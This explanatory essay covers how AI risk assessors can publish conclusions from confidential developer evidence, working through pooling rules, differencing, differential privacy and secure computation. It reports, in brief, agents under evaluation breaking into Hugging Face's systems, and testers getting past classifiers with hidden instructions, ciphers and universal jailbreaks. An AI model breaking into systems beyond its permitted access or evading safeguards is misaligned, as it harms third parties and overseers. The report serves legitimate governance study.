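# Publishing AI risk conclusions drawn from confidential evidence: pooling, anonymity, bands and redaction

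## What assessors learn in confidence and what a public report must protect

Much of the evidence about the risks of advanced AI systems is confidential. The companies that build the systems hold it and share parts of it with government institutes, regulators and outside evaluators, on the understanding that those bodies will not publish all of it. An assessor is a body that sees such evidence and writes a public report from it. A contributor is a developer, other firm or state whose evidence goes into that report. Disclosure control is any change an assessor makes to a publication to prevent readers from learning protected facts from it. The term comes from official statistics, where government offices have long published tables based on confidential returns from households and firms.

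An assessor can publish one figure calculated from several contributors' figures (pooling), or give a result without saying whose it is (anonymization). It can replace a score with a range that contains it (a band), or state only whether the score is above or below a set level (a threshold verdict). It can publish a document with passages removed (redaction), or move those passages to an annex that only named readers may see. Which method works depends on what the assessor wants to protect, and from whom.

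### Who sees the evidence, and what it consists of

Government institutes have some of the closest access to developers' systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Government testers found several ways past the safeguards, including instructions hidden in material that a model reads, requests written in cipher, and universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work across many topics. The developers then used the findings to strengthen their defences. Until a developer fixes such weaknesses, the testers' findings could be used to defeat the safeguards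 on a commercial product.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has had unusually deep access for an outside evaluator. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems Anthropic uses to watch its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company shared existing internal documents and answered questions in writing and in conversation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the incident but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026). They received a more complete set of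 transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

Regulators and state offices mostly receive written reports. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send quarterly summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must also publish an annual incident report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for reports on each model, including how developers use it to develop or evaluate other models, and New York's RAISE Act adds more reporting duties. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Californian nor the European text specifies which facts about internal use a developer must give. Two developers could therefore both comply but submit reports that an assessor would struggle to compare.

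Assessors receive test results on models that the public has never used, and findings about where safeguards fail. They also receive incident records: logs, transcripts of what agents did, and the company's own reconstruction of events. Companies also give them accounts of internal use, which no outsider could work out from a released product. Charnock and colleagues list questions that such an account should answer, including how long models work without a human steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

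Results on unreleased models probably matter more than they did a few years ago. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted in July that leading developers had begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed their own risk thresholds. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. The Axios report relies on anonymous sources, and readers without access to the models can't check the claim.

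Developers attach conditions to evaluators' access. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators (outside staff who work inside the company) could publish, although both companies had endorsed evaluators' independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over the full text, that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it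 made major redactions.

### How close international science panels get

International science panels have less direct access to the evidence than any of these bodies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, and they describe it as a synthesis of existing research. It therefore depends on what developers and their testers have chosen to release. For example, the evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks includes security analyses by AI companies. On biological weapons, a central finding is that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Readers learn from this what the companies decided, but not how close the test results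 came to ruling out such help.

Bengio and colleagues add that most risk-management initiatives remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the draft, and the writing team kept full discretion over the content. Such review can correct mistakes, but it does not oblige a company to disclose what it has withheld.

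The UN panel is newer. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its mandate excludes military AI. It first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In a preliminary report issued on 1 July, the members wrote that most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. On 21 September they published a first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an advance unedited version.

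The panel based that brief on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. OpenAI had redacted nonpublic information from the report on that investigation. If the panel worked from the published version, its account of the incident rests partly on a text from which the company under investigation had removed material. METR and Redwood said they had adjusted structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments, and that the editing removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The UN panel, like other readers, had to take that assurance on trust. The panel also observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a good argument for letting some body examine incidents from all of them.

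Nobody has yet settled which body that should be. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford proposal written while states were negotiating the panel's design, set out an advisory council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups. Later proposals deal more directly with access. In its preliminary report, the panel suggested a UN-based platform for continuous dialogue between developers, states and scientists. Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel and noted a call for an international institution able to "enable verification", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. In an open letter, 463 AI experts ask for an international body to which organisations would have to report containment failures (cases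 in which a model gets out of its test environment). They want those reports to become public eventually, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. In a November paper summarised in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes that developers notify a regulator in confidence about sufficiently capable models.

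None of these proposals, as reported, would give the UN panel itself the right to read a developer's confidential files. In late 2026 it still relies on inviting evidence. The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, and the panel's next annual report is due to inform the second Global Dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

### Trade secrets, identities and hazardous details

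A trade secret is information that earns its owner money because competitors lack it. Charnock and colleagues give examples from internal use: how a company divides its computing power, the existence of a large new training run well before release, and the points in the training pipeline at which it uses its own models. They also mention the worry that admitting to little human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. An assessor should distinguish this worry from trade secrecy. Embarrassment does harm a developer, but reluctance to discuss a weak safety practice does not make that practice a trade secret.

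Another reason to protect the contributor's identity is that developers may otherwise stop cooperating. METR and Redwood acknowledged to Reuters that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Leaving out a name can relieve that pressure, at least while readers cannot guess it.

Hazardous details are information that would help someone cause harm, whoever owns it, such as a working jailbreak, an unrepaired flaw in a monitoring system, or a step in making a pathogen. Neither the developer's permission nor removing the developer's name makes such a detail safe to print. Charnock and colleagues add misaligned models to the usual list of attackers. Such a model, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, might use published descriptions of safeguards to evade them.

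A single fact can fall into several of these categories. The design of a company's monitoring system has commercial value to a rival and shows an attacker where to probe, but an assessor also needs it to judge whether the monitoring works. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, and that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

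### Who might extract them

Statisticians use the term "intruder" for anyone who tries to recover protected facts from a publication, even legally and with innocent motives. Intruders differ mainly in what they know beforehand.

Ordinary readers, such as journalists, investors and customers, have only public facts, but many facts about AI are public. Release dates, company blog posts and press reports on incidents can all help readers match an anonymous result to a name.

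A rival developer can infer more from a public report than a journalist can, because it understands the technology well enough to recognize the significance of remarks a journalist would overlook. If it contributed to a pooled figure, it can subtract its own share to learn about the others' combined contribution. According to Reuters' sources, companies also fear that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors. The measures under discussion include having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

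Pooling and anonymization offer almost no defence against a malicious user, who needs only one usable detail and has little interest in whose model failed or by how many points.

A foreign state may combine all of these advantages with intelligence of its own, including stolen documents that it can match against the published text. It may want trade secrets for its developers and hazardous details for its security services. It can also be an authorised reader if the assessor circulates a restricted annex to member governments.

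### Identity, attribute and inferential disclosure

What an intruder gains from a publication can take three forms:

- Identity disclosure: the reader works out whose result it is. For example, an assessor describes an unnamed model as tested in the week before its release, and only one company released a model in the following week.
- Attribute disclosure: the reader learns what a particular contributor's result is. For example, an assessor writes that all four participating developers failed a test of their safeguards, so anyone who knows that a certain company took part knows that it failed.
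- Inferential disclosure: the reader cannot be certain of the result but can make a close guess. For example, a rival combines a pooled average with the participants' scores on similar public tests and estimates one company's result to within a few points.

A reader can identify a company without learning its confidential information, or learn the information without identifying the company. In the example of the four developers, every result is the same, so a reader knows each company's result without having to match them. A reader may also recognise the company behind an anonymous case study and still learn little, if the assessor gave only a wide band.

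Inferential disclosure is the hardest of the three to rule out, because any informative report improves somebody's guesses about the contributors. An assessor therefore has to decide how accurate a guess to allow. Hazardous details don't fit this scheme well, since a working attack does damage whether or not a reader can connect it with a contributor.

### Why protection costs the reader something

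Disclosure control is difficult because the facts that intruders want are often the same ones that other readers need. Charnock and colleagues observe that a shift of computing power towards internal use can indicate how fast a company is automating its own AI research, which a government would very much like to know. The same figure could reveal the company's research strategy to competitors and might push them to accelerate. An author who publishes the figure to inform the government also gives it to those competitors.

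Each remedy that Charnock and colleagues suggest makes the figure less useful in some way. A normalised or high-level summary shows the pace of change but not the absolute scale. Delaying publication protects plans while they are sensitive, but the public learns of a risk later than it might have wished. Disclosure to a regulator, or to a third party bound by a confidentiality agreement, gives that reader all the detail, but everyone else has to rely on the reader's judgment.

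Such reliance is already part of public debate. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a parliamentary committee a conclusion from an AISI letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. AISI holds this view while remaining "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes AISI's view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". As quoted, these conclusions name no system or test, so a sceptical reader has little more than AISI's reputation to go on.

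How much a given protection makes a report less useful depends on the decision the reader faces. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves out developers' names. That may matter little to a minister who wants to know whether safeguards are improving across the industry, but a hospital choosing between two suppliers needs the names.

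## Adding up figures from a handful of developers

Pooling usually protects contributors well when there are thousands of them, but with only five it may protect hardly anyone, since each contributor can subtract its own figure from the total.

*Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical offices, illustrates the problem with mining companies. If a region has only one mining company, the region's mining turnover is that company's turnover. If it has two, each can subtract its own turnover from the total to learn the other's. Even in a region with 51 mining companies, if one has 99% of the turnover, the total is a close estimate of that company's turnover, and a competitor in the next region will probably know which company it is. A company that notices this may refuse to answer the next survey or answer it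 inaccurately.

### When a statistical office withholds a total

Statistical offices mostly use three rules to decide whether they can publish a total. In the formulas below, X is the total and x₁, x₂ and so on are the contributions, from largest to smallest.

- Minimum-contributor rule: withhold the total if it has fewer than a set number of contributors, usually three.
- (n, k) dominance rule: withhold it if the n largest contributors supply more than k% of the total, that is, if x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100)X.
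- p-percent rule: withhold it if the total minus the two largest contributions is less than p% of the largest, that is, if X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100)x₁.

*CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, by Linehan and Dineen, gives the same three rules to Ireland's statistics office. The minimum of three stops any one contributor from working out another's exact figure, since each of three firms can learn only the sum of the other two figures. The dominance and p-percent rules guard against close estimates. They make sense only if no contribution is negative and outsiders can tell who the largest contributors are, as they often can in frontier AI.

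Suppose five developers, A to E, report 120, 60, 12, 5 and 3 safety incidents to an assessor. The assessor wants to publish the total, 200.

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Five contributed | Publish |
| (2, 85%) dominance | A and B supply 180 of 200, or 90% | Withhold |
| p-percent, p = 15 | 200 − 120 − 60 = 20; 15% of 120 is 18 | Publish |
| p-percent, p = 20 | 200 − 120 − 60 = 20; 20% of 120 is 24 | Withhold |

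B poses the greatest risk because it can get closer to a rival's count by subtraction than anyone else in the pool. It subtracts its own 60 incidents from the total of 200 and concludes that A had at most 140, which is about 17% above A's actual count of 120. A can conclude only that B had at most 80, a third more than B's actual 60, and C can conclude only that A had at most 188.

The p-percent rule directly tests B's estimate of A's figure. B's error is the combined contribution of C, D and E, and p is the smallest error the assessor will accept, as a percentage of A's figure. Choosing p therefore means deciding how accurately a developer's closest rival may estimate its figure, which is more a policy question than a statistical one.

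Hundepool and colleagues prefer this rule to the alternatives. Some offices have traditionally combined a minimum number of contributors with a limit on the single largest share. Under a 90% limit, such an office would publish a total of 100,000 in which the two largest companies supplied 50,000 and 49,000. The smaller of those two could then estimate the other's figure at 51,000, only 2% too high. A limit on the two largest shares together catches this case, but it also withholds some totals that are reasonably safe. With a total of 110,000 and leading contributions of 52,000 and 50,000, the runner-up's estimate is 60,000, more than 15% too high. That is enough for a p-percent rule at p = 10, yet the matching dominance rule withholds the total. (The matching value of k is 100 × 100/(100 + p), so the 85% limit in the example of the five developers is about as strict as p = 17.6.)

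### What rivals know besides their own figures

So far B has known only its own figure and the total. If B and C shared their figures, they could subtract their combined 72 from the total of 200 and conclude that A's count is at most 128, which is less than 7% above the true figure. Hundepool and colleagues point out that even if rivals are unlikely to conspire, a financial adviser working for several companies would have the same knowledge. An outside evaluator with contracts at several AI developers could be in that position too. Raising the minimum number of contributors is a poor remedy, since the assessor can't usually tell how many of the figures an outsider already holds.

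B may also know roughly what the small developers reported. If it can estimate the 20 incidents of C, D and E to within 50%, its estimate of A's count will be wrong by at most 10, or about 8%. Statisticians account for this with an extended rule, which assumes that such prior estimates are accurate to within q percent. They withhold the total if the contributions other than the two largest add up to less than p/q times the largest. With p = 15 and q = 50, those contributions would have to total at least 36. They total 20, so the figure fails the extended rule even though it passed the ordinary one at p = 15. AI companies disclose some of their incidents themselves, which helps rivals make such estimates.

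Hundepool and colleagues call it absolutely essential to keep the values of p or k confidential, and the example of the five developers shows why. Suppose B knows that it is the second-largest contributor and that the assessor published the total under a rule of p = 15. B can then infer that C, D and E together had at least 15% as many incidents as A. Since A, C, D and E had 140 between them, A can have had at most 140/1.15, which rounds down to 121. The true number is 120. Announcing p would therefore reduce B's margin of error from 20 incidents to one. The assessor can safely tell readers which rule it uses, but they then have to trust that it chose a sensible value, which is awkward because its job is to make other people's secrecy more tolerable.

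Common ownership also changes the result, because an office has to combine the figures of companies with the same owner before applying the rules. If B owned D, the pair would have 65 incidents, leaving 15 for C and E, and the total would fail at p = 15.

Some totals that fail can still be published with a contributor's consent, which statisticians call a waiver. If A agrees to publication, the largest figure that still needs protection is B's 60. A can estimate it only as 80 or less, so the total passes even at p = 20. Only A, the dominant developer, has to consent here, and a developer that already publishes its own incident count has little reason to refuse. US farm statisticians use waivers for some estimates, but every party at risk has to agree, each can revoke its consent, and the agreements come up for renewal every five years.

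In European foreign trade statistics, only companies that ask for protection receive it. The tables are so detailed that the standard rules would have blanked out a very large part of them. Hundepool and colleagues report that for a long time there were no serious complaints about this arrangement. An AI assessor could copy it, though developers under public scrutiny might all ask for protection.

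The rules suit quantities such as incidents, dollars or hours of computing, but they are less reliable for scores with a ceiling. If five developers' average pass rate on a safety test is 98%, their scores add up to 490. Any four scores total at most 400, so readers can work out that every developer scored at least 90%, even though no contributor dominates the total and it passes all three rules. For scores, an assessor also has to check what readers can infer from the upper and lower limits.

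### Subtracting one published figure from another

A total that is safe to publish alone may reveal a confidential figure when published alongside other totals. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of a sector whose production, in millions of euros, is 56,600. The statistical office withholds the figure for one subsector and publishes the other two, 47,600 and 8,002. Readers can recover the missing figure by subtraction, which statisticians call differencing: 56,600 − 47,600 − 8,002 = 998.

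The usual solution is complementary suppression, withholding a second cell that is not itself sensitive. If the office also removes the 8,002, readers know only that the two missing subsectors add up to 9,000, so the sensitive figure could be anywhere from 0 to 9,000. The office could drop the sector total instead, but then readers would lose the number most of them want.

To protect one cell in a table with both row and column totals, the office generally has to hide at least four cells: the cell itself, another in the same row, another in the same column, and the cell that completes the rectangle. Even then, the totals limit the possible values. In a small example in the handbook, the hidden cells add up to 7 in the first row, 3 in the second row, 6 in the first column and 4 in the second column. The top-left cell can't be more than 6. The cell below it can't be more than 3, so the top-left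 cell must be at least 3. The office has to check whether a range of 3 to 6 is wide enough to protect the contributor.

Hiding two cells in the same row also fails to protect them if each comes from a single company. Each company knows its own figure and can subtract it to work out the other, however large the numbers are. A table of AI incidents by type would probably contain many such cells, because for several types only one developer would have any incidents to report.

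Differencing also works between publications. Suppose the assessor reports 200 incidents among all five developers in one document, and 197 in another that covers only the four developers who signed a voluntary code. Both totals pass the p-percent rule at p = 10, but anyone who reads both learns that E, the developer who did not sign, had three incidents. An assessor therefore has to compare every new total with its earlier ones and with any that other bodies have published for an overlapping group. The same subtraction becomes possible between editions of a report if developers join or leave the pool. The total may also rise or fall because of that change alone.

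### Adding random noise

Withholding cells leaves the published numbers accurate, but other methods of disclosure control deliberately introduce errors. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much random error a publication needs. A procedure meets the standard if changing one contributor's figure to any other value it could have had changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

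One common way to meet the standard is to add random noise to the result, drawn from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest change that one contributor could make to the result. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times that scale.

If five developers each report a pass rate between 0% and 100%, any one of them could move the mean by up to 20 percentage points. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 points, and half of the time the published mean would be wrong by more than 14 points. With 500 developers, each could move the mean by at most 0.2 points, and the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.28 points, which few readers would notice.

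Differential privacy is attractive because its guarantee holds even against an intruder who already knows every other contributor's figure, whereas suppression fails completely against such a person. But with only a handful of developers, a meaningful guarantee requires too much noise. Relaxing ε to 5 reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 6 points, but the factor rises to 148, which is hardly a guarantee. For incident counts, the assessor must first set a maximum per developer so that Δ is finite. With a maximum of 150, the noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of 212, more than the total of 200 in the example above.

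Repeated publication makes the problem worse, because under the basic accounting the values of ε add up. Four quarterly means, each published at ε = 1, give a total of 4 for the year. To keep that total to 1, the assessor would have to quadruple the noise in each mean, to a standard deviation of about 113 points on a 100-point scale.

An assessor could protect single incidents instead of developers. One incident changes the total by only one, so at ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 and the total would remain useful. But a rival would still learn nearly as much about A's 120 incidents as it would from the exact total. If an assessor says a figure is differentially private, readers can't tell what is protected unless the assessor also states whose contribution the protection covers. Secure computation lets contributors calculate a total without showing anyone their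 individual figures, but it would not change what readers can infer from that total once it is public.

### Data exchanges between competitors in the US

American antitrust authorities have also had to decide when a pooled figure is safe. They worried mainly that competitors might use shared data to coordinate prices or wages. But in their policy statement on health care providers, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission accepted that surveys of prices and pay can help buyers make better-informed decisions and help providers price their services more competitively.

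The authorities therefore offered a "safety zone" for exchanges that met certain conditions. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *DOJ Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Statements*, a third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and the report had to be anonymized and combine data from at least five participants, none of which supplied more than 25% of the total. The authorities wrote the policy for health care, but it served as a framework for exchanges in many industries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces Withdrawal of Information Sharing Safety Zone*.

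The 25% limit is much stricter than a typical p-percent rule. The second-largest participant can estimate the largest participant's figure by subtracting its own from the total. If no participant supplies more than a quarter of the total, at least three quarters remains, so the estimate is at least three times the true figure. A p-percent rule at p = 20 would allow an estimate that was only 20% too high. The five developers with 200 incidents far exceed the 25% limit, since A alone supplies 60%.

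In early February 2023 the Justice Department withdrew the policy statements, calling them outdated. Appel (2023) reported that it also considered them "overly permissive", including on information sharing. According to Faegre Drinker, the reasons included the greater use of algorithms and of techniques for undoing anonymization. The department replaced the fixed conditions with a case-by-case approach, so companies can no longer rely on meeting a set of numbers.

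The old conditions are still a useful checklist. But their withdrawal matters for any private body that might pool data on behalf of competing AI developers, because the developers' lawyers can no longer point to a safe harbour. It matters less to a government assessor that collects figures for its own report. The age condition would also make the figures less useful in AI, where a three-month-old figure may describe a model the developer has already replaced.

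### How the FTC reported on three AI partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has published findings about a group too small for pooling to help much. In January 2024 it used its legal powers to demand documents about three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), with the material "aggregated or anonymized as necessary" to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

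The staff used figures for the sums invested that were already public: $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. If those amounts had been secret, publishing their total of $24.3 billion would have been about as risky as publishing the total for the five developers. Amazon could have subtracted its own $8 billion and worked out that Microsoft had invested at most $16.3 billion, a limit 19% above the true figure. The total would have passed the p-percent rule at p = 15 and failed at p = 20.

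For confidential terms, the staff used phrases such as "at least one partnership" and "multiple partnerships". With only three partnerships in the group, readers can sometimes decode these phrases. For example, the report finds that multiple partnerships restrict the AI developer's ability to share certain benefits with other cloud providers. Anthropic is the developer in two of the three partnerships, so any two must include at least one of its own. A reader can therefore deduce that at least one of Anthropic's agreements contains such a restriction, although the staff did not name the company in the finding.

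"At least one partnership" protects the companies better but gives readers less information. The phrase is true whether the term appears in one, two or all three agreements, so readers can't tell whether the practice is normal or exceptional.

The staff also quoted internal documents without naming the company, and blacked out details that would have identified it or revealed its terms. In a blog post about the report, the FTC quotes a cloud company employee who complains that a few large customers hoard scarce chips because they get steep discounts, but the size of the discounts is left out. The report adds that some of the discounts for AI partners were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. Its public comparisons are a Google discount of around 56% over three years and an industry guide's figure of 6% as reasonable for a much smaller commitment to Amazon. Because these figures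 are so far apart, readers can infer little about the actual discounts from "significantly larger". The staff warned that they could not compare these discounts with ones that cloud companies negotiate privately with other customers.

At least one cloud company received its AI partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one partnership contract required the partners to exchange financial and performance data. A cloud company with such data may be able to subtract both its own figure and its partner's from a pooled industry total. An assessor that applied the ordinary p-percent rule would underestimate what that company could learn.

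### California's annual incident report

California's *SB 53* will soon require the state to pool incident data from AI developers. Its Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A report includes the date, why the incident qualifies as critical, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

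From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual incident report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and anything that other laws prohibit the office from disclosing.

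The first edition is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. As of August 2026, the entry showed no filing.

The state will give readers few other ways to learn about the incidents. The original reports are exempt from California's public records law. The developers' summaries on internal use are exempt too, and the annual report doesn't have to cover them. The Attorney General or the office may pass individual incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Some recipients of the annual total may therefore already know about some of the incidents it covers.

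The section that requires the report sets no minimum number of contributors and no limit on any developer's share, so the office will have to choose its own rules. The office's incident counts may be very small. If it reports that it reviewed no incidents, readers learn that no developer's report made it into that year's review. If it reports three, a developer that submitted two learns that all the others together account for one. Counting incidents from internal use separately would be valuable, but it would make the counts even smaller.

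Pooling also protects developers less when companies have already disclosed some of the incidents, because journalists can subtract those from the total and look for the source of the rest. The office could ask those companies for permission to describe their incidents openly. This would make the report far more informative, but the developers left in the pool would be fewer and easier to identify.

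## Computing a total without anyone seeing the individual figures

Pooling normally requires a collector, such as a statistical office or regulator, that sees every contributor's figure before publishing the total. Some contributors won't trust any collector. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a group of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing it to one another. Cryptographers developed the theory in the 1980s, and organisations have since used it for auctions, tax fraud detection and disease surveillance.

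Multi-party computation (MPC) aims to ensure that the parties learn no more than they would if a trusted outsider had collected their figures and announced only the result. This description of the aim comes from *Bluebell* (2024), a paper on proving the properties of randomised programs.

### Splitting a number into random shares

The simplest form of MPC is additive secret sharing. Suppose three firms, F, G and H, had 12, 7 and 4 safety incidents last year and want to know only the total. They agree to count as if on a clock numbered 0 to 99, so 104 becomes 4 and 212 becomes 12.

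Each firm splits its figure into three shares. F picks two at random, 61 and 85, and then chooses the third, 66, so that the three add up to 212, or 12 on the clock. F keeps the first share, sends the second to G and sends the third to H. G and H split their figures in the same way.

| | Share held by F | Share held by G | Share held by H | Sum on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F's figure | 61 | 85 | 66 | 12 |
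| G's figure | 38 | 90 | 79 | 7 |
| H's figure | 5 | 47 | 52 | 4 |
| Column total | 4 | 22 | 97 | 23 |

Each firm adds up the three shares it holds and announces the sum. The announced sums are 4, 22 and 97. They add up to 123, which is 23 on the clock, and 23 is the true total.

If G and H compared their shares of F's figure, 85 and 66, they would learn nothing about it. F's remaining share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, and each possibility gives a different figure for F. A share of 60 would mean 11 incidents, and a share of 61 would mean 12. *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (2019) includes a formal proof of this property for three parties. But once the firms announce the total of 23, G and H can together subtract their own figures, 7 and 4, and find that F's is 12.

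### The Boston pay-gap study

For over a year, the City of Boston and the Boston Women's Workforce Council tried to measure pay gaps by gender and ethnicity across the city's employers. *User-centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-preserving Analytics* (Bestavros, Lapets and Varia, 2017) reports that more than 100 employers supported the effort, but worries about confidentiality stalled it. No single institution would accept liability for a leak, including a major local university originally enlisted to carry out the study.

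Boston University then built a web application that used a two-share version of secret sharing. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) describes how employers contribute data, the university runs the server, and the council receives the result. Each employer enters total earnings by gender, ethnicity and job level in what looks like an ordinary spreadsheet. The software hides each figure by adding a random number to it. The university can see the masked figures but not the random numbers, which the software encrypts so that only the council can read them. The parties get the true total by subtracting the sum of the random numbers from the sum of the masked figures.

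This protects employers only if the university and the council do not collude, since together they could unmask every company's figures. Bestavros and colleagues argue that the council had good legal reasons not to collude, because holding the raw data could expose it to lawsuits. They add that contracts can forbid and penalize collusion.

The team deliberately chose a simple method. They spent nearly two years discussing the system with executives, lawyers and other non-technical staff, often with only a whiteboard or slides. In a project of this size, the time people need to agree and submit their data matters far more than computing time.

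The council ran the calculation in 2015, 2016 and 2017. The 2017 round covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. For every dollar a white man earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The gender gap was larger than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated. Employers also receive benchmarks for comparing their own pay gaps, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *2023 Annual Report* (2023).

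The study still runs every two years. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that 101 organisations supplied 125,000 employee records for the 2025 round. The gender gap in base pay had fallen from 21 cents to 12 since 2023, while the racial gap had grown from 27 cents to 31. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes how the state has since adopted the technology for pay data that companies must report by law. A state can therefore require companies to report without making them reveal their individual figures.

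### Pooling data on cyberattacks with SCRAM

SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) is a closer precedent for AI incidents, because it had few contributors and their data could embarrass them. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented it in *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020).

Companies were unwilling to describe cyberattacks in detail because they feared damage to their reputations and didn't want competitors to learn about their defences. They could pool this data only by giving it to a trusted third party, which might suffer a breach or disclose the data by accident. Many companies therefore refused to share it, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*.

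SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each company encrypts its data, a central server calculates the totals, and the result stays encrypted until every company has applied its own secret key. No company's data can be decrypted without that company's cooperation. But any participant can block the result by withholding its key, which could be a serious weakness if developers expected an unflattering total. Boston's employers can't block the result this way, since they can go offline once they have submitted their data.

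The first test involved seven large companies, which averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. They supplied data on their defences and on their losses from 50 security incidents over two years. The researchers matched the losses to failures of specific security measures from a standard list of nearly 200. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* lists the three most expensive kinds of failure, each costing more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malware, allowing communication through unauthorised ports (the numbered channels through which computers exchange data), and managing security logs poorly.

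A participant could learn which failures were costing the group most, compare its defences with those of its peers, and adjust its spending. In the 2024 lecture *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, Daniel Weitzner of the SCRAM team applied sector-wide figures to an example town. With average security, the town has a 1.6% chance of an incident each year and an average loss of $157,688 if one occurs, so its expected loss is about $2,500 a year. If its security were 30% worse than average, the model's estimate would rise to about $12,000.

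Many other companies that the team approached were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing. AI developers could well hesitate in the same way, so an assessor proposing such a system to them might do better to start with a less sensitive figure than safety incidents.

### What the total still reveals

Encryption protects the inputs only until the parties reveal the result. *A Formal Model for Secure Multiparty Computation* (2023), which uses the Boston study as an example, excludes the disclosed output from the method's security guarantees.

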